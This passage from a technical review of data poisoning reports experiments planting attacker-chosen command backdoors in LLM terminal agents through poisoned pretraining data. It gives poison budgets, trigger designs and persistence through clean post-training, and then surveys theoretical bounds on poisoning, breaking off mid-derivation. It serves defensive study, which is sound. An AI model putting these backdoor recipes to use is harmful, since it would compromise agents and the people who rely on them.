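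Zhang and colleagues tried smaller budgets only for gibberish. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size, and the behaviour still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or 1 million poisoned tokens. They also tried 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, but do not claim clear success. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, which is between these two budgets. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how many poisoned tokens are needed to produce gibberish, even though only one of them included post-training. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of rate from that of count, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

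### An attacker-chosen command

Hu and colleagues built command-line agents and tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour in them, which was to run a command of the attacker's choosing whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned only that pretraining corpus. At a rate of 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 short documents.

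Post-training had three stages, all with clean data. The models first trained on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal tasks, and then on about 9,400 safety preference pairs. Finally, they went through reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and drew 32 answers to each. They report the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contains the attacker's command, and the share of all answers that contain it. The table gives both measures after the last stage, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

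| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
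| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

The planted behaviour was hard to notice without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned agents never produced the command on an ordinary set of terminal tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to copies of the test requests that lacked the trigger. Their scores on general benchmarks were within one point of those of unpoisoned models. Agents trained without poison never produced the command.

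Clean post-training did little to remove the behaviour. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the attack with the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. With the rare string, it succeeded on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Before post-training, the success rates were only 30.2% with ordinary text and 0.4% with the rare string, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format the agent uses. A developer who tested the model straight after pretraining could therefore badly underestimate the backdoor.

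These figures also depend on how the attacker writes the poison. Hu and colleagues tried two forms at the same rate, and the table shows the more effective one. With the other form, the 4-billion-parameter models succeeded on 3.2% of requests with ordinary text and on 0.0% with the rare string. A poison count therefore applies to only one way of writing the poison, and a better way might lower the count.

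### One success in 32 tries

The two measures differ most for the rare string, where 10.5% of requests succeeded at least once but only 1.8% of single tries succeeded. Hu and colleagues prefer the first measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. A failed try does the attacker little harm, since the agent usually continues with the task.

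The gap shows that requests differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. If every try had the same 1.8% chance of success, the share of requests with at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

The measured share of requests that produced the command at least once was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in a small group of requests, where about one try in six works ($1.8/10.5 \approx 17\%$). With the ordinary-text trigger, more than half the tries worked on requests that succeeded at least once.

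Repeating one request 32 times is also different from making 32 different requests. If an attacker's trigger reached the average 4-billion-parameter agent in 32 unrelated tasks, the attacker would have about a 44% chance of at least one success, because some of the tasks would probably come from the vulnerable group. With only one attempt, the chance of success would be 1.8%.

### Ordinary text against a rare string

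At 4 billion parameters, ordinary text worked as a trigger about nine times as often as a rare string, even though clean text almost never contains the rare string and so cannot contradict the poison. The ordinary trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally on a targeted organisation's computers, and the agents responded to the kind rather than to particular examples. After the first stage of post-training, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time on examples that were not in the poison and 92.2% of the time on examples that were.

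However, the ninefold gap may come partly from the requests in which the triggers appeared. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set something up, where running an extra command is a natural step. The rare string appeared in material attached to unrelated tasks, so the agent had to drop or extend its task to obey. Moving the string to a random place in the request made little difference (12.5% instead of 10.5%). Nobody has tested the rare string in requests that suit the command equally well.

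Fine-tuning results suggested the opposite, because a date-based trigger needed far more poisoned examples than a rare phrase did. The benign conversations in the date experiment contained many near misses, whereas clean web text presumably contained few for the trigger that Hu and colleagues chose. The number of poisoned examples an ordinary trigger needs may depend on how often clean data contradicts it.

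An attacker who uses a rare string as the trigger must also place that string somewhere the agent will read it. If an ordinary trigger occurs in the victim's own requests, the attacker has nothing left to do once the poison is in the corpus. This case is an exception to NIST's rule that a backdoor attacker must act both in training and in use, and it resembles a subpopulation attack on one organisation's users.

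### What a 0.1% rate would take

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. They cite an estimate that well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the copies that developers download are made. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data they used, so these edits would poison up to 0.27% of it. The same edits may poison much less of newer corpora. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the more recent open corpus Dolma 3. The edits would alter about 0.004% of its documents, though the share of tokens may differ.

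Posting comments would be harder still. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, about 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 500,000 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 385 million pages:

$$\frac{500{,}000}{0.0013} \approx 385 \text{ million}$$

The figure for 250 documents was about 190,000. The command-running backdoor is therefore a much more serious threat if it also works at poisoning rates far below 0.1%.

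### What smaller budgets achieved

Hu and colleagues tried such budgets in further runs. They again trained the 4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, but trained the smaller models on 15 or 40 billion, so that every model saw about 25 tokens per parameter. They ran each setup only once because of the computation required. The table shows success after all post-training, with the 0.1% run from the same seed for comparison.

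| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
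| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Ordinary text | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Ordinary text | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

Five more runs used 250 documents, covering both triggers in each of the two smaller models and the ordinary-text trigger in the largest. None of the five agents produced the command in the final test. Each was tested on about 1,000 requests, so it is unlikely that any of them would produce the command on more than about 0.3% of such requests.

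The 250 documents here were much shorter than the 250 that planted gibberish. The rates in the table imply about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Matching the gibberish attack's total token count takes about 2,500 of the shorter documents, or 500,000 tokens. In the four runs of that size, the attack succeeded on between 0.0% and 1.4% of requests.

Zhang and colleagues' study is a better comparison because it also used 100 billion training tokens and clean post-training. Gibberish persisted with 1 million poisoned tokens. With 10 million, the rare string made the 4-billion-parameter agent run the command on 0.8% of requests, and with 100 million, on an average of 10.5%. The harder behaviour needed at least 100 times as many poisoned tokens for a weaker result. The gap is large, but the exact factor is unreliable because the two studies differ in model design,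 corpus, post-training and test.

Unlike gibberish, a planted command requires the model to reproduce exact text, and to do so in a conversation format that never appeared in the poison. The clean post-training data also contained tens of thousands of terminal tasks with correct commands, which may compete with the planted one. A gibberish attack succeeds as soon as the trigger disrupts the model, which also happened in the failed attack on safety training.

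The number of documents needed is least certain for the most effective attack. Hu and colleagues tested ordinary text in the 4-billion-parameter model with 500,000 documents, which gave 92.7%, and with 250, which gave zero. They tested nothing in between, so the number needed could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

### Rate, count or noise

With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of requests to the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.8% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter model. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the attack should have worked at least as well on the larger model, because larger models were easier to poison in the main experiments.

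The rate fits slightly better, since 50,000 documents were 0.025% of the smaller corpus and 0.01% of the larger. For the 4-billion-parameter model, success rose from 0.8% at a rate of 0.01% to 20.0% at a rate of 0.1%. Interpolating between these points on logarithmic scales gives a success rate of about 3% at 0.025%, still far below 20.8%, and a smaller model should do worse than 3%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model reached only 0.6% at a higher rate of 0.07%, although its size might explain that.

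Another run fits neither account. In the main experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. That was four times the rate of the run on the shorter corpus, with ten times as many poisoned documents. The attack's success rate averaged 4.0% and reached 9.4% in the best run. The shorter corpus may have helped the attack, perhaps because the model had less clean text per parameter, but one run cannot establish that.

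Random variation could account for all of this. In the main experiments, three 1.7-billion-parameter runs with identical settings ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, a thirtyfold spread as large as the gap between 0.8% and 20.8%. Results for the hidden tool call in fine-tuning also varied widely between seeds. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal between 0.01% and 0.0005%, where less poison worked better, to noise from single runs. The reversal also appeared when they placed the rare string elsewhere in the requests (0.4% and 1.7%), so it probably came from the training runs rather than the choice of test.

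The decline below 0.1% is more believable. Both lower-rate runs of the 4-billion-parameter model fell below the weakest of its three runs at 0.1%, which reached 3.8%. These experiments support the view that a difficult behaviour needs much more poison than gibberish does, but they do not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows. A direct test would train one model size on corpora of several lengths, each containing 50,000 poisoned documents, and repeat each run with several seeds. Such a test would be expensive, because each of the 4-billion-parameter runs took four and a half days to pretrain on 16 graphics processors.

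### Persistence and model size

Success after post-training rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues saw no sign of a limit up to 4 billion parameters. They expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but say that confirming this would require more training than they could afford. However, every model in the main experiments trained on 100 billion tokens, about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Attacks may have succeeded more often on larger models partly because those models had less clean text per parameter, which developers usually avoid by enlarging the corpus along with the model.

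In the experiments on rival companies, by contrast, clean fine-tuning removed more of the planted, untriggered preference in larger models. Triggers may explain the difference, because clean conversations never contain them and so cannot train the response away. But some triggered backdoors also persist less in larger models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports one that persisted at up to 91% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and at 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of model size only for the attack that made the model repeat its prompt.

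The studies also measure persistence differently. Graf and colleagues compared the preference before and after fine-tuning and reported the share that remained. Hu and colleagues could not do this because their agents hardly showed the behaviour until they had learned the conversation format. Their figures therefore reflect both how much of the backdoor survived and how well the model could carry it out. Larger models are better at producing any exact command, so success could rise with model size even if clean training removed the same share of the backdoor at every size.

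The attacker's command was also fixed. Hu and colleagues did not test behaviours that adapt to the situation, such as adding flaws tailored to the code the agent is editing, and they call this an open question. In fine-tuning, insecure code was the hardest of three behaviours to plant. If the same holds in pretraining, an attacker would need more poison to plant tailored flaws than to plant a fixed command.

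## What learning theory says each goal must cost

Every poison count so far comes from an experiment, so it depends on how good the attack was and how the victim trained. Learning theorists avoid this by assuming the strongest possible attacker and the best possible learner. Their results match the experimental finding that attacking one known target takes far fewer poisoned examples than causing general damage. They fit less well with the finding that a fixed number of poisoned examples can keep working as datasets grow.

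Most of the results use the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework. Emails arrive from a fixed stream, and an unknown rule from a known class, such as all linear classifiers, gives each one its true label. The learner sees $N$ labeled emails, of which a share $p$ is poison. With high probability, it must return a classifier that misclassifies at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new emails. It must do this for every stream and every rule in the class, so the limits describe the worst case. Real data may be easier to protect.

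### Malicious noise

The basic result on indiscriminate attacks dates from 1993, when Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker with unlimited computing power who sees everything the learner does. Each training example has a probability $p$ of coming from him, and he can give it any content and any label. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if

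$$p \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, this holds for every nontrivial class of rules and any number of examples. Equivalently, a poison rate of $p$ can force an error of at least $p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.1% when $p$ is 0.1%.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls the method of proof "induced distributions". The attacker arranges the data so that it looks the same under two different truths. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of all mail comes from one bank, that this mail is either all spam or all legitimate, and that the learner already labels all other mail correctly. The attacker adds copies of the bank's mail with the wrong label. Correctly labelled mail from the bank makes up a share $(1-p)\varepsilon$ of the training set, and the attacker's copies make up a share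 $p$. These shares are equal when $p = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The bank's mail then has as many "spam" labels as "legitimate" ones whichever is true, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of $\varepsilon$. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both kinds of mail increase in the same proportion.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit as $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$. The same construction gives this limit if the bank's mail is a share $2\varepsilon$ of the total and the error is averaged over lucky and unlucky guesses. In both versions, the tolerable poison rate is roughly proportional to the error.

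The averaging argument gives a matching upper bound on the damage. Suppose the learner picks the rule that gets the fewest training examples wrong. Each mistake then has a loss of 1, so $B = 1$, and poison can raise the share of clean examples the learner gets wrong by at most $m/n = p/(1-p)$. With enough data, the same limit holds for new emails. Against the best learner, an indiscriminate attacker therefore adds about one percentage point of error for each percent of poison.

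Ordinary training can do worse than this. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, ResNet-18 lost 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and the linear classifier lost 11 points on IMDB. Developers minimise a loss that can be much larger than 1 for a single example, and their datasets may be too small for training error to predict test error closely.

Computing time also limits how much poison a learner can tolerate, because finding the rule with the fewest errors can take impractically long. Kearns and Li gave a general method that runs in reasonable time, but it tolerates a poison rate of only about $\log(s)/s$, where $s$ is the number of examples the learner would need without poison. If $s$ is 10,000, that is around 0.1%, whatever the size of the dataset. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* lists later methods that tolerate more, for linear classifiers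 on certain well-behaved data.

### A target known in advance

A targeted attacker sees the test input before choosing the poison. Theorists measure a learner's vulnerability to such attacks by the share of inputs the attacker could get misclassified if he targeted each one separately. This share can be far larger than the error of any single poisoned model because each input can have its own poison set.

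The attacker here usually replaces up to $pN$ examples of his choice, whereas Kearns and Li's attacker gets a random selection. Being able to choose makes an attacker at least as strong, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out. The budgets are still comparable, because *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) proves that in a large sample, random selection rarely gives the attacker much more than a share $p$ of the examples.

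*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proved that learners can resist poisoning whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. The learner splits the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. In the simplest version, it uses $\sqrt{bN}$ groups to resist $b$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$. With a million examples, 100 of them poisoned, that makes 10,000 groups of 100, and the poison can reach at most 1% of the models. With 100 million examples and the same number poisoned, there are 100,000 groups of 1,000, so each model is better and the poison can reach at most 0.1% of them.

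If the budget grows in proportion to the data, the expected loss can approach one, so the attacker can make the model misclassify almost any input they choose. Gao and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers. The inputs lie on two circles, one directly above the other, and a flat boundary halfway between them separates the positive upper circle from the negative lower one. To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted boundary now fits all the data perfectly, so an accurate learner outputs it and misclassifies the target. The arcs can contain a small fixed share of the data, and the attacker can place them to target any point.

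This proof applies to learners whose error on clean data is well below the poison rate. A learner that gives up some of that accuracy can protect most inputs. Gao and colleagues also tested four kinds of classifier on real data and found that accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than less accurate ones. They suggest that models that memorise their data are easier to mislead about a single input. Two standard ways of discouraging memorisation, dropout on the inputs and a penalty on large weights, did not help.

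### VC dimension and the factor of 100

The number of inputs that a learner must leave exposed depends on how flexible its class of rules is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can shatter any three points that are not in a row, but they cannot shatter any four points, so $d$ is 3. For linear classifiers with 99 features, $d$ is 100.

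Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that if the attacker knows his target and can replace a share $p$ of the training set, the smallest share of exposed inputs that a learner can guarantee is

$$\varepsilon = \Theta(d\,p)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". They assume that some rule in the class is always right. With $d = 100$ and $p = 0.1\%$, the formula gives 10%, ignoring constants. For the same poison rate, an indiscriminate attacker can force an error of about 0.1%.

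An example with a million emails, of which the attacker can change 1,000, shows where the factor of 100 comes from. Nearly all the emails are of one common kind, and the rest are split among 99 rare kinds, each making up 0.05% of the stream, or about 500 emails. The class shatters the set of 100 kinds, so the learner can learn a rare kind's label only from emails of that kind. An attacker who wants a wrong answer about one rare kind relabels all 500 of its emails, and the learner can then do no better than guess.

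With 1,000 examples, either attacker can overturn only one or two rare kinds of email, which make up about 0.1% of the mail. The indiscriminate attacker has to choose them before he knows which emails will arrive, so his damage is limited to that 0.1%. The targeted attacker chooses after seeing his target, so he can succeed if it belongs to any of the 99 rare kinds. Together those kinds make up about 5% of the mail, which is the same order of magnitude as the formula's 10%.

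The constants matter a lot in this example. Hanneke and colleagues prove that in the worst case at least $dp/32$ of the inputs are exposed, up to a cap of 1%, and that some learner keeps the share below $42dp$. Here the lower bound is 0.3% and the upper bound is 420%, which guarantees nothing. Their learner splits the data into about $7pN$ groups and takes a vote, but each group has only about 143 examples, far too few to learn a class with a VC dimension of 100. At a poison rate of 0.001%, each group would have about 14,000 examples and the upper bound would be 4.2%. In the two-circles example, $d$ is only 3, so even at 0.1% poison some learner leaves at most 12.6% of inputs exposed, although an accurate learner leaves nearly all of them exposed.

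The worst-case formula may also overstate the danger. For linear classifiers on data spread evenly in all directions, Gao and colleagues found that the attacker needs a poison rate of the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, rather than the worst-case $1/d$. With 100 features, the required rate is about 10% instead of 1%, again ignoring constants.

The formula gives little information about large neural networks. If a network can fit any labelling of its $N$ training inputs, then $d$ is at least $N$, so $dp$ is at least the number of poisoned examples. Even one poisoned example then makes the guarantee worthless. But for a class this flexible, no learner could guarantee accuracy from $N$ clean examples either.

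An attacker can change the answer on ambiguous inputs by corrupting fewer examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if even the best rule in the class gets some share of emails wrong, then for every deterministic learner there is a stream on which an attacker can double that share with a budget of about $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose recipients mark half of all copies of a newsletter as spam and the filter follows the majority. Among a million copies, the two totals typically differ by about 1,000, so the attacker can usually get whichever answer he wants by changing about 1,000 labels. With 100 million copies, he needs to change about 10,000. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' finding that their attack succeeded more often on images that the clean network classified with little confidence.

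### Unlimited poison with correct labels

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled examples. If the class contains the true rule, he can hardly raise the overall error. A learner that fits all its training data still fits the $N$ clean examples, so its error remains of order $d/N$, up to logarithmic factors. But he may be able to force an error on an input of his choice.

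Suppose that emails are points on a line from 0 to 1 and that all of them are legitimate. The learner marks one interval as spam, the longest one that contains no training email. An attacker who wants a certain email marked as spam adds legitimate emails in all the other gaps until the target's gap is the longest. The attacker can do this to any email that is not in the training set, yet each poisoned model is wrong only within one short gap. A learner that marks the shortest possible interval as spam is safe from this attack. Both learners fit the training data perfectly, so the first one is vulnerable because of how it chooses among the rules that fit.

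For some classes, no choice of learner helps. Blum and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers with two or more features when inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. In one construction, the clean examples are all positive and lie on a circle on the surface of a sphere. The attacker adds negative examples from a second circle that touches the first only at the target. The learner cannot tell whether the true rule labels only the first circle positive or only the second circle negative, and these two rules label the target differently.

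If all inputs stay a fixed distance away from the boundary, a safe learner exists, but in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. Support vector machines can have the same problem when the attacker adds only one example. Blum and colleagues show that for some data with $k$ features, a support vector machine leaves more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs exposed to a single correctly labeled example unless it has at least

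$$\frac{e^{k/128}}{768\,\varepsilon}$$

training examples. With 2,048 features and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, that is about 1.2 million. Feature collision also succeeded with one poisoned image, against a last layer with 2,048 weights. That classifier was not a support vector machine and its data were not the worst case, but the proof shows that success with a single example is not an oddity of one experiment.

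When the attacker can add up to $m$ examples, all correctly labeled, Blum and colleagues find that about $dm/\varepsilon$ training examples are enough to keep the exposed share below $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, and that some hypothesis classes need that many. With $N$ training examples, the exposed share is therefore $\varepsilon \approx dm/N$, which matches the formula of Hanneke and colleagues. Having to use correct labels therefore does not change how the number of poisoned examples needed grows when the learner is ideal. The large number of clean-label examples needed in image experiments must come from something else, such as the data and networks used.

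### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

VC dimension describes a whole class of rules, but some inputs are much easier to learn than others. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, therefore consider one input at a time. Let $n_0$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets that input right with a fixed high probability. They conjecture that, given $N$ training examples, no defense can tolerate more than about

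$$\frac{N}{n_0}$$

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. Beyond that dose, the attacker can reduce the learner to guessing. He knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples. The intuition is that a learner needs to see about $n_0$ clean examples, and once one example in $n_0$ is poisoned, a sample of that size will usually contain some poison.

The other half of the claim, that a good defense can tolerate about this many, rests on a proof about majority voting. The learner splits the data into $N/n_0$ groups, each large enough to train a model that usually gets the input right. Suppose $n_0$ is 1,000, and 80% of the models give the right answer while the other 20% all give the same wrong one. With a million examples there are 1,000 models, and the attacker must change 300 votes to produce a tie. With 100 million examples, the attacker must change 30,000.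 The learner must be able to learn from as few examples as possible, because a less efficient one needs larger groups and so has fewer votes.

Wang and colleagues prove the limit only for certain kinds of task. In one, $k$ classes are perfectly separated, but the learner doesn't know their names. It needs about $k$ clean examples to learn them, and poisoning about one example in $k$ is enough to defeat it. In another, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner must memorise each one's label. With $M$ inputs, it needs about $M$ clean examples, and the attacker needs about $N/M$ poisoned ones.

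For subpopulation attacks, this second task gives a lethal dose of the same order as the proof by Jagielski and colleagues. If a kind of email makes up 0.5% of a stream and nothing else reveals its label, the learner needs about 200 emails to see one of that kind. Among 100,000 emails, the lethal dose is then about 500, the number of clean emails of that kind.

A more general argument starts from two possible truths that produce the same data except in a share $\delta$ of cases. A learner with far fewer than $1/\delta$ examples will probably see none that distinguishes them, and an attacker can make one truth look like the other by changing a share $\delta$ of the training set. Wang and colleagues prove both statements and use them to study classes whose inputs are normally distributed.

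These two statements imply the conjecture only if about $1/\delta$ clean examples are also enough to learn the answer, which is not true when labels are very noisy. Suppose recipients mark 51% of the copies of a newsletter as spam. A learner that follows the majority needs about 2,500 copies to be right five times in six, so the conjectured dose among a million copies is about 400. But about 510,000 of the million labels are "spam", so the attacker would have to flip about 10,000 of them to overturn the majority. The conjecture therefore seems safest for inputs whose labels are nearly certain.

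### Limits of information and weaknesses of learners

The table shows how the amount of poison an attacker needs against an ideal learner grows with the dataset, ignoring constants. It assumes a VC dimension of 100 and, for the last column, an input that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn.

| Training examples | Poison for 1% overall error | Poison to expose 1% of inputs to a targeted attack | Lethal dose for one input |
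|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 1 million | 10 million |

The number of poisons in every column grows in proportion to the size of the training set. With generated images, however, 50 to 100 poisons were enough for most attacks, whether the network was trained on CIFAR-10 or the much larger ImageNet.

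A small poison count does not by itself show that the learner was weak. Suppose the best learner needs 100 photographs of each class to recognise a given picture. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so $n_0$ is 1,000 and the lethal dose is about 50 images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so $n_0$ is 100,000 and the lethal dose is about 13. The attacks with generated images used at least this many poisons, so even an ideal learner might have failed. The larger dataset offered no more protection because its task was also harder. Theory predicts that tolerance will grow only when developers collect more data for the same task.

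Feature collision on a frozen network is a clearer case of a weak learner. The network's features were so good that a few dozen labeled images would probably have been enough to learn to tell dogs from fish. An ideal learner with 1,800 images should therefore tolerate dozens of poisons, but a single poison worked every time because the last layer could fit every training image. A learner that classified each image by a majority vote of the 50 training images with the most similar features would probably have been unaffected by the poison.

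Developers have a reason to use learners that fit every example. A learner that ignores isolated examples is harder to poison, but it also ignores a genuine photograph of a rare bird if the training set has only one. Training separate models on separate groups of the data has a similar drawback, since each model learns from only a small part of it. No learner can avoid this tradeoff entirely for rare inputs, because a few false examples of something rare can look exactly like a few true ones.

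The planted preference between rival companies fits neither category neatly. The clean text seems to have favored neither company, so even an ideal learner had no correct answer that more clean text could reinforce.

These limits all apply to inputs that the attacker has not altered. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) proves that if he can also alter inputs when the model is in use, then in some problems a vanishingly small share of poisoned training data is enough to make nearly every answer wrong.

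## Why narrow and triggered goals stay cheap as models and datasets grow

Theory predicts that an attacker who targets unaltered inputs needs more poison as the developer collects more clean data for the same task. Triggered attacks seem to be an exception, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whether the training corpus had 12 billion or 260 billion tokens. Researchers have proposed three reasons: clean data may never contradict the poison, networks that learn their own features may respond to weaker triggers, and large models may need few repetitions to memorise something. All three could be true, but they make different predictions about which other goals will still need little poison as models and datasets grow.

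### Clean data that never contains the trigger

By the averaging argument, an attacker needs more poison when the goal causes a larger rise in average loss on clean data. A backdoor need not raise that loss at all. If a word occurs in no clean email, a filter can classify every clean email correctly and still let through any email containing that word. Its clean loss is as low as an unpoisoned filter's, so the argument gives no minimum amount of poison. Adding a million clean emails would not change the weight the filter learned for that word from the poison, because none of them contains it.

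Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers with two labels. The attacker takes $m$ random spam emails, adds a trigger that does not change what they are, labels them legitimate and slips them into the training set. The developer then picks any rule from his class that fits all the training data. If some rule in the class can label natural emails correctly and triggered spam as the attacker wants, the backdoor works on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of triggered spam, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $m$ is of the order of

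$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. The number of clean examples does not appear. With $d = 100$, $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula gives about 1,030 poisoned emails, ignoring constants. That is 1% of a dataset of 100,000 and 0.001% of one of 100 million.

The proof relies on the same principle as ordinary learning. A rule that fits enough random samples of clean mail will also classify new clean mail correctly, and a rule that fits enough random samples of triggered spam will treat new triggered spam as it treated those samples. The model therefore learns two tasks at once during training, and the number of poisoned examples is the sample size for the attacker's task.

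A backdoor requires a class of rules that can label natural inputs correctly while giving triggered inputs the labels the attacker wants. Manoj and Blum measure this ability by the memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of unnatural inputs that the class can label in every possible way while still labeling natural inputs correctly. If the capacity is zero for the triggers available to the attacker, no backdoor of this kind exists. A capacity of $k \geq 1$ allows $k$ different backdoors at the same time.

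Linear classifiers can have spare capacity for a backdoor or none, depending on the clean data. If inputs have 1,000 features but the clean data occupies only a 600-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least 400. With enough spare dimensions, even a randomly chosen trigger works with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions the clean data leaves unused. But if clean inputs fill a solid region around the origin and the boundary must pass through the origin, any tilt of the boundary misclassifies some natural inputs, so the capacity is zero.

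Clean data covering the whole input space does not protect a model that is more flexible than its task requires. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly along a line, with a true rule that switches label four times. If the developer's model class allows 20 switches, the capacity is at least eight, because each tiny exception uses two of the 16 spare switches.

A developer can also shrink the capacity deliberately. If he knows that a gap of a certain width separates the two classes, he can accept only linear classifiers that keep this gap. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger moves inputs by no more than the gap allows, none of these classifiers fits a sufficiently poisoned training set. He can tell from the failure to fit that something is wrong.

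The theorem explains why the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can be independent of the amount of clean data, but not why that number is as low as 250. The theorem's number grows with the VC dimension $d$, which is presumably enormous for a language model with billions of parameters. The formula gives a number that is always enough, and in experiments larger models usually needed no more poison than smaller ones. The theorem also assumes that the model fits every training example, which large language models do not.

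As the dataset grows, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs should stay constant for longer if the trigger is rarer in clean text. Suppose a phrase appears once in every billion tokens of clean text and is always followed by normal text. A corpus of 12 billion tokens would contain 12 clean passages with the phrase, a corpus of 260 billion would contain 260, and a corpus of 26 trillion would contain 26,000. An attacker's 250 documents would outnumber the clean passages in the smallest corpus but make up only about 1% of all passages with the phrase in the largest. The attacker can avoid this dilution by using a random string as the trigger.

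### One poisoned example with a strong trigger

Manoj and Blum's attacker uses ordinary spam with a trigger added. An attacker who can make his example extreme may need only one, as Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved. In the simplest case, the developer trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ by minimising

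$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\, w\cdot x_i)$$

The first term penalises large weights, and $C$ sets how much the training examples count relative to that penalty. Every example whose score $y_i\, w\cdot x_i$ is still below 1 adds $C\,y_i x_i$ to the weights.

The attacker adds one example of length $r$ in a random direction. Suppose that its score is still below 1 when training ends. It has then raised its own score by $Cr^2$. If clean examples have length at most $R$, and the cosine of the angle between any of them and the random direction is at most $\tau$, then all $n$ of them together can lower that score by at most $C n\tau R r$. So if

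$$r^2 - n\tau R\, r > \frac{1}{C}$$

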